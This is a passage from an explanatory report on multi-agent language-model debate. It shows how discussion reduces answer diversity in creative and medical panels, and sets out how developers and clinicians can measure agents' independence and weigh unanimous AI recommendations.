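Repeated samples start out similar, but discussion can also reduce existing differences. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on creative tasks, such as proposing scientific ideas and solving practical problems with a few household objects. Five agents each wrote an answer, then read the others' answers and revised their own in two rounds. A judge agent chose the best final text.

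The researchers ran each debate several times and compared the chosen texts from five runs. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different texts a set effectively contains. For five texts, the score ranges from 1 if they are all the same to 5 if they are completely different.

In one experiment, the agents ran on models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. When the judge chose among the agents' first answers, the diversity score was 3.41 for scientific ideas and 2.89 for practical problems. After debate, diversity fell to 3.29 and 2.63, but quality rose by 6.4 and 5.3 points on a 100-point scale, so the agents benefited from reading one another's work.

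The losses are modest, at about 4% and 9%. After debate, the mixed panel's results still varied more than the first answers of the Qwen or Gemma model alone. Part of this variety may come from the particular models in the mix, but the researchers did not report each model's scores separately.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the loss of variety by two processes. Agents drift from their starting positions as they absorb other answers, and an agent that reads every answer shifts toward the most common view. Personas did little to slow either process. In panels running on Qwen3-8B, agents acting as an economist, a psychologist, a lawyer, a doctor and a historian began with more varied answers than agents without personas, but then lost variety at about the same rate. The loss was slower when each agent read only the two answers most different from its own.

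These results apply only in part to medicine. A creative task has many good answers, but a patient usually has one correct diagnosis, so a panel should become less varied if it is approaching that diagnosis. The experiment with five model families also compared the results of separate debates, not the members' answers within a debate. In addition, a change in wording can affect the score without changing the idea. Still, the mechanism the researchers propose does not depend on the task being creative. Medical agents also read one another's answers, and in the exam study by Shang and colleagues, three different models gave more similar answers after exchanging opinions.

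### Measuring independence before discussion

If panel members influence one another, their final answers cannot show how independent they were before the discussion. Suppose three members make independent errors at first, then discuss every case until they agree. Their final answers will always be right or wrong together, so the correlation between their errors will be 1, as it could be for three copies of one model.

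Final agreement is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In Wang and colleagues' system, almost every discussion ended in agreement, because agreement was the condition for stopping. On MedQA, final agreement had an AUROC of 0.51, little better than chance, compared with 0.68 for agreement among the first eight answers. The error rate was 13.4% for questions the system settled at once and 58.2% for those it settled in the fourth round.

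Developers should therefore save each member's first answer, along with the reasons and evidence for it, before showing that member anything from another. MAC's turn-taking does not allow this, but a developer could collect all the first answers in parallel and then start the discussion.

For cases with known diagnoses, researchers can use these first answers to calculate error correlations, shared wrong answers and the at-least-one-correct rate, with plain runs as the control for personas. They can also compare the majority choice among the first answers with the panel's final answer to count how many errors the discussion corrected and how many correct answers it lost. In HMS-12, for example, the first lists contained the kidney disease that the mixed-vendor team later dropped.

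### What unanimity among personas means to a clinician

Agreement among three personas on one model is some evidence that the answer is stable, but it is not equivalent to three doctors reaching the same conclusion. Unless there is evidence that the personas make different errors on similar cases, a clinician should give their agreement about as much weight as three matching runs of one prompt.

Disagreement is often more informative than agreement. If the first answers differed, or the panel needed several rounds to agree, the case deserves a closer look even when the final report sounds confident. Unanimity is less reassuring on difficult cases, where a clinician is most likely to want a second opinion. Agreement between models from different vendors is usually better evidence, though they can also share a wrong answer.

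Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat a unanimous recommendation as a hypothesis that a human still has to check. The clinician should first compare the findings the agents cite with the patient's record and images. In 16.6% of audited cases, agents misread the case or described findings that it did not contain. The clinician should also check whether the agents' reasons are compatible. A radiologist persona's opinion deserves extra weight only if it points to something specific on the scan that the clinician can verify.

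Accepting a wrong recommendation can make a doctor's judgment worse than it would be without help. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in which physicians trained to use AI lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy when they saw erroneous suggestions from a language model. The effect could be larger if a panel presents the same wrong suggestion as the shared view of three specialists. A panel's report should therefore state which underlying model each member runs on and show the members' first answers next to the final one.
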